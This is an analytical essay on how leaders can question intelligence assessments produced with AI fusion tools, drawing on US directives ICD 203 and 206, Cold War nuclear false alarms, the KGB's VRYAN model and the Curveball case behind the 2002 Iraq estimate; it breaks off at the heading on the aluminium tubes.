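# How leaders can question intelligence assessments produced with AI

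## What an assessment tells a leader and what machine fusion changes

An intelligence assessment is a finished document in which analysts state judgments about a matter of national security, nearly always on incomplete evidence. The analysts work from raw reports, such as a satellite image, a transcript of an intercepted call, or an agent's account of a meeting. The most senior readers, called principals, are presidents, ministers and national security advisers. They have to decide how far to believe a judgment before they decide what to do about it.

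A leader who knows that a warning depends on one old photograph, that the analysts who wrote it have little confidence in it, or that another agency reads the evidence differently has reason to wait or to ask for more. A leader who sees only the headline can only accept it or rely on instinct. Intelligence services and armed forces now use AI for a growing share of the work of sorting and combining evidence, which could remove leaders' grounds for doubt, leave them unchanged, or provide better ones.

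### From raw report to briefing

In a fictional example, a leader receives a warning that a hostile state's mobile missile launchers are leaving their garrison. The warning is based on three pieces of information. A satellite image, nine hours old and partly obscured by cloud, shows long vehicles on the road outside the base. In an intercepted radio call, someone asks for fuel trucks for the brigade. A human source has heard from a relative in the barracks that the commander has cancelled leave.

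*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the British government's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals agency, GCHQ, describes four functions in Britain's work of turning such scraps into advice. Officials set requirements, the agencies collect intelligence, all-source analysts weigh the results of every kind of collection alongside public material, and finished products go to decision-makers. In practice, the four functions overlap.

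Detail drops out at every step. The linguist who writes up the radio call reports the line about fuel trucks and leaves out twenty minutes of other talk. The handler replaces the agent's name with a sentence about his access. An imagery analyst sees grey shapes under cloud and types "probable launchers". The all-source analyst then works to a deadline from three short reports and some history of the brigade. She writes that the brigade is likely dispersing to prepare for combat, adds that her confidence is low, and leaves out most of what she read. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, says that a few strong pieces of evidence support the central argument in a typical product.

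The briefing is even shorter. Some leaders read assessments on a secure website, and others have a personal briefer. A briefer with two minutes might say that launchers are leaving the garrison and that analysts see preparation for combat. The briefer has then left out the age of the image and the relative in the barracks, and may also have left out the word "low."

Hughes and colleagues regard this narrowing as normal practice and propose the same treatment for technical facts about AI. In their scheme, analysts start with a model's error rates and the origin of its training data, reduce these to two measures (the model's accuracy and its past consistency), and merge the two into one rating, which then influences the wording of the assessment. Readers with the expertise could ask for the underlying details. The drawback is that a single rating can hide different weaknesses. In the launcher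 case, a detector that fails under cloud could get the same rating as one that its makers tested only in summer.

### What ICD 203 and ICD 206 require

Two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, limit how much analysts may leave out. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) recounts how the standards grew out of a law that Congress passed in 2004 after the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

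ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, covers how analysts reason and write. Analysts should identify the sources behind a judgment and describe whatever affects their quality, including age, access, motive and the chance of deception by the adversary. An assessment of the launchers that followed these standards would mention the nine hours, the cloud and the relative.

Analysts have to distinguish how probable an event is from how sound their basis is for saying so. The probability words have fixed ranges. "Roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 per cent, "likely" means 55 to 80, and "very likely" means 80 to 95. Analysts may not state a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence. This rule prevents confusion, but it also puts the confidence level in a separate sentence that a hurried briefer can easily drop. Analysts should also explain what causes the uncertainty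 and name developments that would change it.

An assessment should also distinguish evidence from judgment. It is information that long vehicles stood on the road, but it would be an assumption that this brigade leaves its garrison only for war. If the warning depends on that assumption, the analyst should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. She should also assess plausible alternatives, particularly where an improbable event would have large effects. Here the obvious alternative is an exercise.

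ICD 203 covers differences between agencies in only one sentence, at the end of a standard about explaining changes from earlier analysis. Under this provision, analysts should consider significant differences fully and bring them to the reader's attention. A leader may want to know about these differences before anything else.

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or ICD 206, sets rules for citing sources. In the products it covers, an analyst must add a numbered endnote whenever a judgment, an alternative or a confidence level depends on a source. The note should point to the most original usable version of the information and must contain an identifier precise enough for a reader to find it. A source descriptor, a short statement about the source's quality, goes in the text or the note. ODNI also strongly encourages, but does not require, a summary statement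 that weighs the sources together and identifies which matter most, which corroborate each other and which conflict. This summary is probably the most useful paragraph in the product for a principal with little time.

Both directives allow products that fall short of the full standards. Most of the detailed provisions in ICD 203 use the word "should", and analysts apply them to suit the product's purpose, timetable and readers. Under ICD 206, copies at a lower classification can omit some or all of their sourcing. In a crisis, an agency may issue a product without full sourcing if it reissues the complete version as soon as feasible and within 30 days. The launchers could disperse, fire and return in far less than 30 days.

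### Three kinds of machine fusion

Machine fusion means using machine learning, including language models, to combine data from several sources into one picture, score or text. It can happen during collection, long before an all-source analyst sees anything, or during analysis.

Detectors handle the first stage. A detector takes an image or a signal and returns a label, usually with a number called the model score. Its developers train it on examples, so its reliability depends on how closely those examples resemble the data it later processes. Rare events are a problem because there are few real examples to train on. Nobody has a large collection of data from real nuclear attacks, so the developers of an AI system for early warning would have to train it on simulated data. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*,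 describes this risk. In the launcher case, a detector draws a box round a grey shape and marks it "launcher, 0.91", but doesn't give the reasons for its score, which the imagery analyst who used to type "probable" could have given for her choice of word.

Other systems merge records and tracks. They estimate whether the vehicle in the image, a radar contact forty minutes later and a unit in a military database are the same thing. If the match is close enough, they join the three into one entry, which might appear on a map as a line heading out of the garrison. This is useful for following mobile launchers, since no single sensor watches them all the time, but the line looks the same whether the match was strong or marginal. Hughes and colleagues also warn that a model's output can blend sources of very different reliability, and that uncertainty compounds when one model's output becomes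 another's input.

Language models work on text. In a common design, the system first searches stored reports for relevant passages, and the model then writes an answer from them. This makes invented answers less likely but still possible. If an analyst asks what the brigade did that week, the answer may be a fluent paragraph that makes the relative's story seem to come from two sources because two reports repeat it.

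Errors of this sort have already reached military planners. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and forces began planning a response. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was false and that AI had helped to produce it. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) reported that officials found the mistake shortly before a planned interception. The two later articles draw on CNN's, so all three amount to one account.

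Armed forces and intelligence services use all three kinds of fusion in 2026. According to Defense One (2026), Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon uses for targeting, uses models to detect objects in imagery and cross-references open sources with what are probably classified databases. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says such technology combines satellite imagery, radar and human intelligence, while the AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Launchers on a road would fall into that group. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude for intelligence assessments, among other tasks, during the strikes on Iran. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) says analysts probably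 reached the model through Palantir's platforms.

The intelligence agencies have moved quickly too. In 2024 SCSP found analytic managers banning generative AI or confining it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. Two years later, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) described the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency reorganising to adopt AI faster. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach.

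### Leaders as a brake on escalation

Much of the reassurance about AI and war depends on political leaders. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, argues that leaders would neither surrender nuclear decisions to a machine nor follow its advice against their own judgment, partly because politicians are usually confident in that judgment. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* presents a related argument alongside the opposing one. The related argument is that leaders want to keep their options open on escalation, so they have strong reasons to resist the automation that some predict will lead militaries into nuclear war. If that is right, a fast, machine-driven war would still need the approval of a leader who is inclined to hesitate.

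Critics doubt that leaders will hesitate before acting on a machine's recommendation. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) warns that once a recommendation is presented as a high-confidence assessment, disagreement can look reckless and delay can look incompetent. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns that commanders under time pressure may defer more and more to machine judgment, in which case human involvement may only delay escalation. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), imagined a scenario in which US and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange and afterwards nobody is completely sure what caused it, although neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons. The scenario doesn't prove how real leaders would behave, but it does show that a leader can hold the formal power to decide throughout and still fail to restrain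 escalation.

Singer's argument is strongest when a leader knows that the advice comes from a machine. But a fused picture usually reaches the leader inside an agency's assessment, presented by a trusted briefer, so refusing to take orders from a computer offers little protection. Singer himself warns that AI can add to misperception and miscalculation, and writes that fabricated material has already misled heads of state.

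The limited experimental evidence mildly favours the sceptics of machine-driven war. Hughes and colleagues took 16 senior British officials through a simulated crisis over election security, using fictitious outputs from a classification system. The officials scrutinised the AI-derived material much harder than they would other sources, wanted corroboration they could interpret, and did not think the material enough on its own for high-stakes action. But they knew that researchers were watching and knew which material came from AI. Hughes and colleagues also expect such caution to fade as people get used to the technology.

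Another objection to the critics is that leaders rarely saw the sources before AI either, and machine fusion cannot take away access they never had. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, defines intelligence in *AI and expertise* as the observation and interpretation that decision-makers delegate to others. No policymaker can watch a foreign missile site in person. In Britain, too, busy decision-makers are supposed to take confidence ratings at face value, and one participant in the study by Hughes and colleagues thought that a report had gone wrong if reading it took any skill.

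This seems right as a description of what reaches a president's desk, but it leaves out what happens when the president asks a question. The endnotes that ICD 206 requires are useful to a reader who has not seen the sources and wants somebody to fetch them. If the president asks how old an image is, the briefer calls the analyst, who opens the report or calls the imagery desk. This works as long as everyone along the way can either answer or find the person who can. Fusion weakens the brake if it leaves someone unable to do either. It could also reduce the number of steps, if a system linked every sentence of an assessment to the report behind it.

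ICD 203 does not explicitly address technology. Its requirement to describe "methodologies" is broad enough to cover an AI tool, but McMahon points out that an analyst may not know that such a tool produced the findings she relies on, and so may not report it. In the launcher case, she could tell the principal that the image was nine hours old, but she would not think to mention that a detector had found the launchers in it and that no imagery analyst had looked at it.

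## How leaders questioned warnings in past nuclear crises

Three Cold War episodes are documented well enough to show both the warnings people received and the questions they asked. In October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers questioned the men who had analysed photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, in meetings that were taped. In 1979 and 1980, American officers had a few minutes to determine whether the Soviet attack shown on their computers was real. In the early 1980s, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, reportedly sent the leadership in Moscow a monthly score for how far the Soviet Union had fallen behind the United States.

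### Cuba, 16 October 1962

On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed western Cuba. Two days later, shortly before noon, Kennedy met his advisers to discuss the photographs. Arthur Lundahl, who ran the National Photographic Interpretation Center, and Sidney Graybeal, a missile specialist, were there to explain them. The CIA titled its memorandum that day "Probable Soviet MRBM Sites in Cuba" (MRBM stands for medium-range ballistic missile).

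The transcript in the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962) begins with Lundahl describing a launch site and two military encampments. One encampment held at least fourteen canvas-covered trailers, each 67 feet long and 9 feet wide. The historian Sheldon Stern, in History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)*, notes that most of the advisers could easily have taken the objects in the photographs for trucks or farm equipment. Kennedy examined the prints with a large magnifying glass.

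Kennedy asked how far along the construction was. Lundahl admitted that his analysts had never seen an installation of this kind, even in the Soviet Union, where U-2 flights had stopped after the Soviets shot one down in 1960. Kennedy then asked how Lundahl knew this was a medium-range ballistic missile. Lundahl said he could tell by its length, and Graybeal handed over photographs of missiles the Soviets had paraded through Moscow.

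Graybeal also explained the limits of the comparison. One Soviet missile was about 68 feet long and could fly 630 to 700 miles. Another was 73 feet long and could fly 1,100. The objects in Cuba measured 67 feet, which pointed to the shorter-range missile, but the analysts could not tell whether the nose cones were on. If they were off, the complete missiles would be up to five feet longer, which would suggest the type with several hundred miles more range. Within a few minutes, the president had heard the identification, the reason for it and the main uncertainty that could change it.

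Kennedy learned less about the missile's readiness. Graybeal told him that it was not ready to fire, and agreed that nobody could say how long it would stay that way. The missile had to be fired from a hard, stable surface, and analysts could not tell from the photographs whether the site had one, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16* (1962).

Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, asked about the nuclear warheads. Graybeal said that the analysts had looked very hard and found no isolated or specially guarded area that would suggest warheads were there. McNamara went further than Graybeal. He could not imagine the Soviets leaving warheads at a site without a fence, so he concluded that the missiles were probably not ready. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked whether the site might already be operational even without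 a fence. Graybeal replied that it depended on whether the crews had surveyed the position and checked their equipment after shipping it from the Soviet Union. If they had, they could fire the one missile lying near its launcher in two or three hours.

McNamara also asked about a hardened installation outside Havana that might hold warheads. Lundahl said that he could not vouch for that from photographs alone and that the atomic energy specialists might be forming a view.

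The advisers met again at 6:30 that evening, this time without Lundahl or Graybeal. *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* (Naftali and Zelikow) gives the transcript. Marshall Carter, the CIA's deputy director, gave the briefing and showed a map with a circle marking the missiles' range. Kennedy asked when the circle was drawn and whether it reflected the new information. Carter believed it was drawn some time earlier, and it didn't reflect the new information. It showed a range of 1,020 miles, but he had just said 1,100.

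McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked the toughest questions. He said a bad guess would be catastrophic and asked how they knew what these missiles were and how far they could fly. Carter answered that they looked identical to missiles the United States had identified in the Soviet Union. Bundy asked how that identification had been verified. Carter cited two years of Soviet test firings and comparison with American missiles. Bundy said he had seen the figures in charts for years and still did not know how anyone knew them. Carter then cited secret material, codenamed IRONBARK, from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the West. But he said he would have to bring in the analysts for the full account.

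McNamara had meanwhile tested the judgment he heard that morning. He told the group that he had spent part of the day with his experts trying to prove that these were not medium-range missiles, and had failed. He still called the exact range a guess. This is about as good as questioning by a senior official gets, because he looked for evidence that would overturn the judgment and reported both the result and what remained uncertain.

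The group received mostly correct answers, though not always for the right reasons. Carter inferred from the absence of radars and oxygen equipment that these were solid-fuel missiles with the longer range. They did have the longer range, but they burned liquid fuel that crews could store at ordinary temperatures. He also estimated that the whole complex could be operational within two weeks, and conceded when pressed that a single missile might be ready much sooner. The group kept returning to the evidence as more film arrived. On 20 October the National Security Council (1962) spent the first twenty minutes of its meeting on the photographs, with Lundahl present.

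### What the questions in 1962 did not uncover

McNamara's reasoning about the fence led him to the wrong conclusion. Evidence that emerged decades later showed that a Soviet ship had brought the first nuclear warheads to Cuba in early October, nearly two weeks before the briefing. The journalist Michael Dobbs later found that the warheads for the medium-range missiles had been stored in a bunker at Bejucal, south of Havana. Carter had named Bejucal that evening as the best candidate for a storage site, but he had also told the president that it differed in many ways from Soviet storage sites and that the evidence was totally inadequate. American analysts eventually discounted Bejucal, partly because it lacked the heavy fencing they expected.

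Graybeal was accurate when he said the analysts had found no sign of warheads. His statement became misleading only when McNamara combined it with an assumption about how the Soviets guarded warheads, and nobody present had evidence to test that assumption. Rusk, the secretary of state, came closer to the right question when he asked whether they had to assume the missiles were nuclear.

The Americans also did not know that the Soviets had sent roughly a hundred shorter-range nuclear weapons, many of them intended for use against an invasion. And the Soviets had more than 40,000 troops on the island, several times Washington's estimate at the time. Both facts mattered directly to Kennedy's options, because the Joint Chiefs were discussing air strikes with a possible invasion to follow. McNamara learned about the short-range warheads only in 1992, at a conference in Havana. Better questions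 on 16 October would probably not have revealed either fact, because none of the photographs the experts had brought showed them. At most, such questions might have led someone to say that the troop estimate was uncertain.

In an earlier estimate, dated 19 September 1962, the US intelligence agencies wrongly judged that the Soviets were unlikely to put ballistic missiles in Cuba. They recognised the military advantage but thought the move did not fit Soviet practice or the level of risk that Moscow usually accepted. A leader who asked in September how the analysts knew would have learned that they were relying on past Soviet behaviour. They had no photographs of the sites, and U-2s did not fly over western Cuba for more than a month before 14 October.

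The estimate also matched what its readers already thought. Rusk told the morning meeting on 16 October that none of them had really believed the Soviets would go this far, according to the John F. Kennedy Library's published text. John McCone, the CIA's director, had been more suspicious. Rusk recalled that McCone had suggested some weeks earlier that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev might want Americans to learn what it was like to live under nearby missiles. McCone therefore had grounds to doubt the September estimate, but the other principals did not act on them until they had a photograph.

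### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

In the Cuban case, a camera supplied the evidence and people interpreted it. By the late 1970s, computers did some of the interpreting. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attack, received data from satellites that detected the heat of a launch and from radars that detected missiles in flight. Its computers combined the data, in an early form of machine fusion that did not use machine learning. They then sent a summary to screens at NORAD's headquarters, the Pentagon, and the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles.

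On 9 November 1979, US warning screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Officers contacted the radar stations, checked the data coming directly from the satellites, and found that no sensor had detected a launch. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system, and the computers had displayed it as real.

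The next false alarm came early on 3 June 1980. Screens at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and then more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The duty officers telephoned NORAD, whose own sensors and displays showed nothing. The warning disappeared and came back, and the Pentagon's screens then showed a different attack from the one on the Strategic Air Command's screens. Three days later it happened again. Engineers traced the fault to a failed computer chip, worth less than a dollar, in the equipment that sent NORAD's data to the other command posts. The messages normally carried zeros where the number of missiles would go, but the chip was putting in twos.

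The two faults required different checks. In June 1980 the error arose after the data had left NORAD, so the screens showed different things and a telephone call was enough to expose it. In November 1979 the false data was in NORAD's own system, and the command posts all displayed the same attack, so matching screens did not confirm that it was real. Officers had to check the readings from the radar stations and satellites, which were still available separately from the combined picture.

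None of this reached President Carter while it was happening, but once it came close. Robert Gates, who worked for the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski and later ran the CIA, described the incident in his memoirs. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack. Brzezinski knew the president would have only minutes to decide, so he asked Odom to call back with confirmation and the likely targets. Odom called back and reported 2,200 missiles, more than he had first said. Shortly before Brzezinski was going to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

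Accounts differ over which false alarm this was. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, and many writers have followed him. But the November alarm came at mid-morning in Washington, when Brzezinski was unlikely to be asleep. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* places the call in June 1980. The hour of the call fits June much better, and the figure of 2,200 looks like an error from the chip behind the June alarm, which was replacing zeros with twos. June seems more likely, which would mean that Gates or Brzezinski later gave the wrong cause, but no published record of the calls confirms the date.

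Brzezinski was sensible to ask for confirmation, but the first answer he received was false. Odom's second call probably drew on the same faulty data as his first, so it made the attack look more certain without adding any evidence.

The Soviets had a similar scare on 26 September 1983, when their year-old satellite warning system reported incoming American missiles that would have landed within 25 minutes. *The War Scare That Wasn't*, by the historian Simon Miles, describes how the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided at once that the alarm was false, and how the General Staff in Moscow accepted his word. Petrov later explained that the system had shown only five missiles and that a real first strike would have used far more. Like McNamara with the fence, he was relying partly on an assumption about how the other side would behave, though his happened to be right.

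### VRYAN and the 1983 war scare

Petrov's system reported an event, so somebody could check whether it had happened. The output of the KGB's computer model VRYAN, whose name abbreviates the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", was harder to check. Most of the public detail about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. A US government panel declassified most of the review in 2015.

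The KGB reportedly developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance between the superpowers accurately without such a model. The database held 40,000 weighted elements. The Board did not know what the elements were or how much weight each carried, but it had heard that they reflected the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planners supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

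The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60 and would have a comfortable margin at 70. By 1984 the score had reportedly dropped to 45. Below 40, which the experts regarded as critical, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The report also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks, but censors have blacked out the source of that claim.

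The Politburo received reports based on the model once a month. If the score fell from 60 to 45, a member could not have told from the numbers why. If the score was a simple ratio, as the Board's description implies, Soviet power might have shrunk by a quarter, or American power might have grown by a third while Soviet power stayed the same. Somebody might also have adjusted the weights. Each of these explanations would call for a different response.

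An even larger problem was a premise that came from the KGB's analysts, not the computer: the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. VRYAN roughly measured superiority, but only the premise linked superiority to danger. New data on coal or currency reserves could not show whether the premise was true. If a Politburo member had asked Bundy's question, how the KGB really knew, an honest official could have explained where the budget figures came from. But to justify the link between a score of 45 and a nuclear attack, he could have offered only the doctrine that the model's designers had started with.

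The KGB also sent its officers abroad to look for signs of a coming attack. It gave its stations, known as residencies, long lists of things to watch. According to the Board's report, these included the president's airborne command post, plans for the succession of American leaders, flows of money and gold on Wall Street, and movements of expensive jewellery and rare paintings. Some officers thought headquarters had drawn up the requirements too hastily. In February 1983 Moscow ordered its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new.

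Compulsory reports can be useful, because a run of empty ones is informative, but the London residency's experience suggests that they didn't work that way. None of the political officers there who worked on the problem believed an attack was near. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow had it wrong, and thought the residency was partly to blame because it had been sending alarmist reports on Western military preparations to satisfy the demand for reports. According to Miles, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, also said that stations had to pass on alarming information even when they doubted it.

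In this way headquarters could confirm its own fear. It asked for signs of war, officers who did not believe war was coming supplied some, and officials then had more reports to justify asking again. A reader in Moscow would have seen similar warnings from several capitals and might have taken them as independent evidence, though all the officers were answering the same instruction. The officers' doubts were the most valuable thing they had to report, but they seem to have mostly left them out.

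### Whether VRYAN influenced anyone

How much this affected Soviet decisions is disputed. The Board was convinced that some Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American attack, and thought a seemingly scientific model would have appealed to men who had nearly all trained as engineers. But it said the extent of VRYAN's influence on the Politburo was "not clear", and it found no link between the model and military plans. The country was already well below the safe level on the KGB's own scale in 1984, yet no attack followed.

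Much of the argument is about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which commanders practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Gordievsky said afterwards that Moscow had feared the exercise might be cover for a real strike. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that fought for twelve years for the release of the Board's report, announced that the report showed the war scare was real. Even basic facts about the exercise have needed correcting. *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival*, used a US Air Force report to correct the exercise's dates in an article by Gordon Barrass, a former British official.

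Miles thinks that the scare is largely a myth and that VRYAN, which he calls RYaN, could not have caused it. He found in the East German and Czechoslovak archives that VRYAN was a research project years from completion. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the fundamental decisions about the project had yet to be made. The intelligence services agreed on a final list of 292 indicators only in 1986. The project's many sceptics included Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service and considered it a waste of time. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official in Moscow, observed that American computers kept mistaking geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and he saw no reason to trust Soviet computers more.

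The Politburo's behaviour is also evidence against a crisis. Its first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, ended its alert on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the simulated use of nuclear weapons. It probably would not have done so then if anyone had expected a surprise attack.

Miles has the better evidence on the narrow question of November 1983. He has documents from the Eastern bloc, while much of the opposing case relies on Gordievsky. But the KGB's own archives remain closed, and retired Soviet officials had reasons to remember themselves as calm. It is also hard to reconcile a model that was scoring the balance of power from 1979 with a research project that had not chosen its indicators by 1983. The two accounts may partly describe different things, one a measure of national strength and the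 other a checklist of attack preparations. The figures of 40,000, 60 and 45 deserve some caution because they come from the Board's sources, many of whom are still secret.

There is better evidence that reporting from abroad was distorted than that it affected the Politburo. Miles cites Gordievsky as saying that residencies were under pressure, and also that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously. The two remarks are consistent, because an organisation can generate alarming reports for years without its leaders acting on them. This is only partly reassuring, since Soviet restraint may have depended on disbelief in the warnings.

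US intelligence agencies, by contrast, reassured President Reagan. In two special estimates, in May and August 1984, they said they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a real danger of war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found this far too confident, given how little the agencies knew about decision-making in the Kremlin. Both estimates mentioned other possible explanations, but the analysts defended their preferred one by explaining away the facts that didn't fit.

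The Board wanted analysts to set out each serious explanation and assess both how probable it was and how much harm would follow if leaders wrongly dismissed it. Little harm would follow if Washington treated Soviet propaganda as real fear, but if it dismissed a real fear, a provocative exercise could bring war closer. A president can use that comparison even if he cannot judge the evidence himself. In the launcher case, an exercise may be the most likely explanation for the vehicles on the road, but a leader would still want to know how much harm each mistake could do.

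If Miles is right, the 1984 estimates reached roughly the correct conclusion. The Board's complaint would still hold, because it was mainly about procedure, and readers of the estimates could not see how thin their basis was. During Able Archer, American officers in Europe noticed that some Soviet forces had moved to an unusual level of alert and chose not to raise the alert level of their own forces in response. The Board thought they had acted correctly, but on instinct, since nobody had given them guidance on what the alert might mean.

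### What the questioners had to work with

Kennedy could look at the evidence, but it meant little to him until Lundahl related it to things a layman could follow, such as a length in feet and a photograph of a similar missile in Moscow. A score built from 40,000 weights has nothing comparable. In the fictional launcher warning, the detector's score of 0.91 contains no measurement that an analyst could pass on to the principal. But an imagery analyst could still open the image, measure the vehicles and give an answer like Lundahl's, provided the process still includes an analyst.

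Having an expert in the room helped most when the expert refused to go further. Lundahl's unwillingness to identify the installation near Havana told the president where the photographs stopped being useful. Carter knew the subject well and still needed the analysts after a few rounds with Bundy. A briefer who had received the judgment in a paragraph from a language model would have needed them sooner, and might not have known whom to send for. (Access had a price too, since Kennedy kept the photographs to a small circle.)

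Using AI to combine intelligence sources could do the most damage, and perhaps also the most good, where leaders rely on independent evidence. The parade photographs, the test firings and Penkovsky's material had reached Washington by separate routes, so a single mistake was unlikely to have affected all of them. In 1979, NORAD's officers could check the radars directly. If an AI system uses a radar contact to identify the vehicles in the launcher image as the missing brigade, and a briefer then cites the same contact as confirmation, the leader hears one piece of evidence twice, as Brzezinski probably did. A system that kept its inputs separate and let an analyst reopen each one in seconds would allow the kind of check that exposed the false alarm in 1979, without the round of telephone calls.

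Questioning a warning takes time. Kennedy had six days between the first briefing and his public announcement of a naval blockade, and he used them to order more flights and call the analysts back. The officers at NORAD had minutes, which was enough only because they already knew which stations to phone. With mobile launchers on the road, a leader might have a few hours, which is long enough to find the imagery analyst and order another picture if someone asks early.

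## The 2002 Iraq weapons estimate

On 1 October 2002 the US intelligence agencies finished a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. People wrote all of it, and American leaders had weeks that autumn to question it. The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Inspectors later found some chemical munitions from before 1991, but no mobile laboratories and no revived nuclear programme.

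Two American inquiries worked out what had gone wrong. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) drew on more than 200 interviews. The committee unanimously concluded that most of the estimate's key judgments were overstated or lacked support in the raw reporting. President George W. Bush also appointed the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, which reported in 2005. Its *Case Study* of Iraq lets readers trace individual judgments from their sources to the estimate.

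### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed biological weapons, largely because they believed it was making them in mobile laboratories. Nearly all their information about the laboratories came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had gone to Germany. The German intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let the Americans interview him.

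The analysts' wording became firmer although the main source stayed the same. In December 2000 they wrote that credible reporting "from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but said they could not confirm it. By October 2001 they judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. In the 2002 estimate they wrote that Baghdad "has" mobile facilities.

Several people had doubts by then. An American officer who met Curveball in May 2000 thought Curveball had a bad hangover, and noticed that he spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of his story but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the mobile laboratories used. Analysts discounted the images and speculated that the Iraqis had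 put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

Nobody had properly vetted the source known as Curveball. The DIA's collectors saw themselves as a "conduit" and left the checking to analysts, who could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically possible. The analysts called him "credible" in the estimate, and the WMD Commission concluded that they apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible. An ordinary reader would have thought it meant he was trustworthy.

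The estimate also attributed the judgment to "multiple sensitive sources". Three other people had each supplied one report. The DIA had issued a notice in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but it had not withdrawn his report or attached the notice to it. Two months later, analysts started using the report again.

The most serious warning came around the time the estimate was finished. Over lunch, a representative of the German service told a CIA division chief that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and that his service would deny this if asked officially. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed the agency had other sources. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's spying operations, also said later that he had not known how much depended on Curveball.

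At a meeting on 19 December, an operations officer said that nobody had vetted Curveball and that the agency shouldn't rely on him. A weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, accurate and corroborated. The aide who had called the meeting sided with the analyst and wrote in his summary that the agencies had judged the source credible after an "exhaustive review". He mentioned the doubts further down, in milder terms.

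Secretary of State Colin Powell spent days at the CIA in early 2003 trying to remove weak material from a speech to the United Nations. He never heard about the doubts, and he used Curveball's information. Who failed to tell him is still disputed. The division chief said he had warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and its director, George Tenet. McLaughlin did not remember a warning, and Tenet denied receiving one. If Powell had asked how many of the reports came from one man, and which American had interviewed him, he might have found the problem without knowing anything about biology. The CIA withdrew the reports in May 2004, after its own officers finally questioned Curveball and he could not explain the wall.

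### The aluminium tubes

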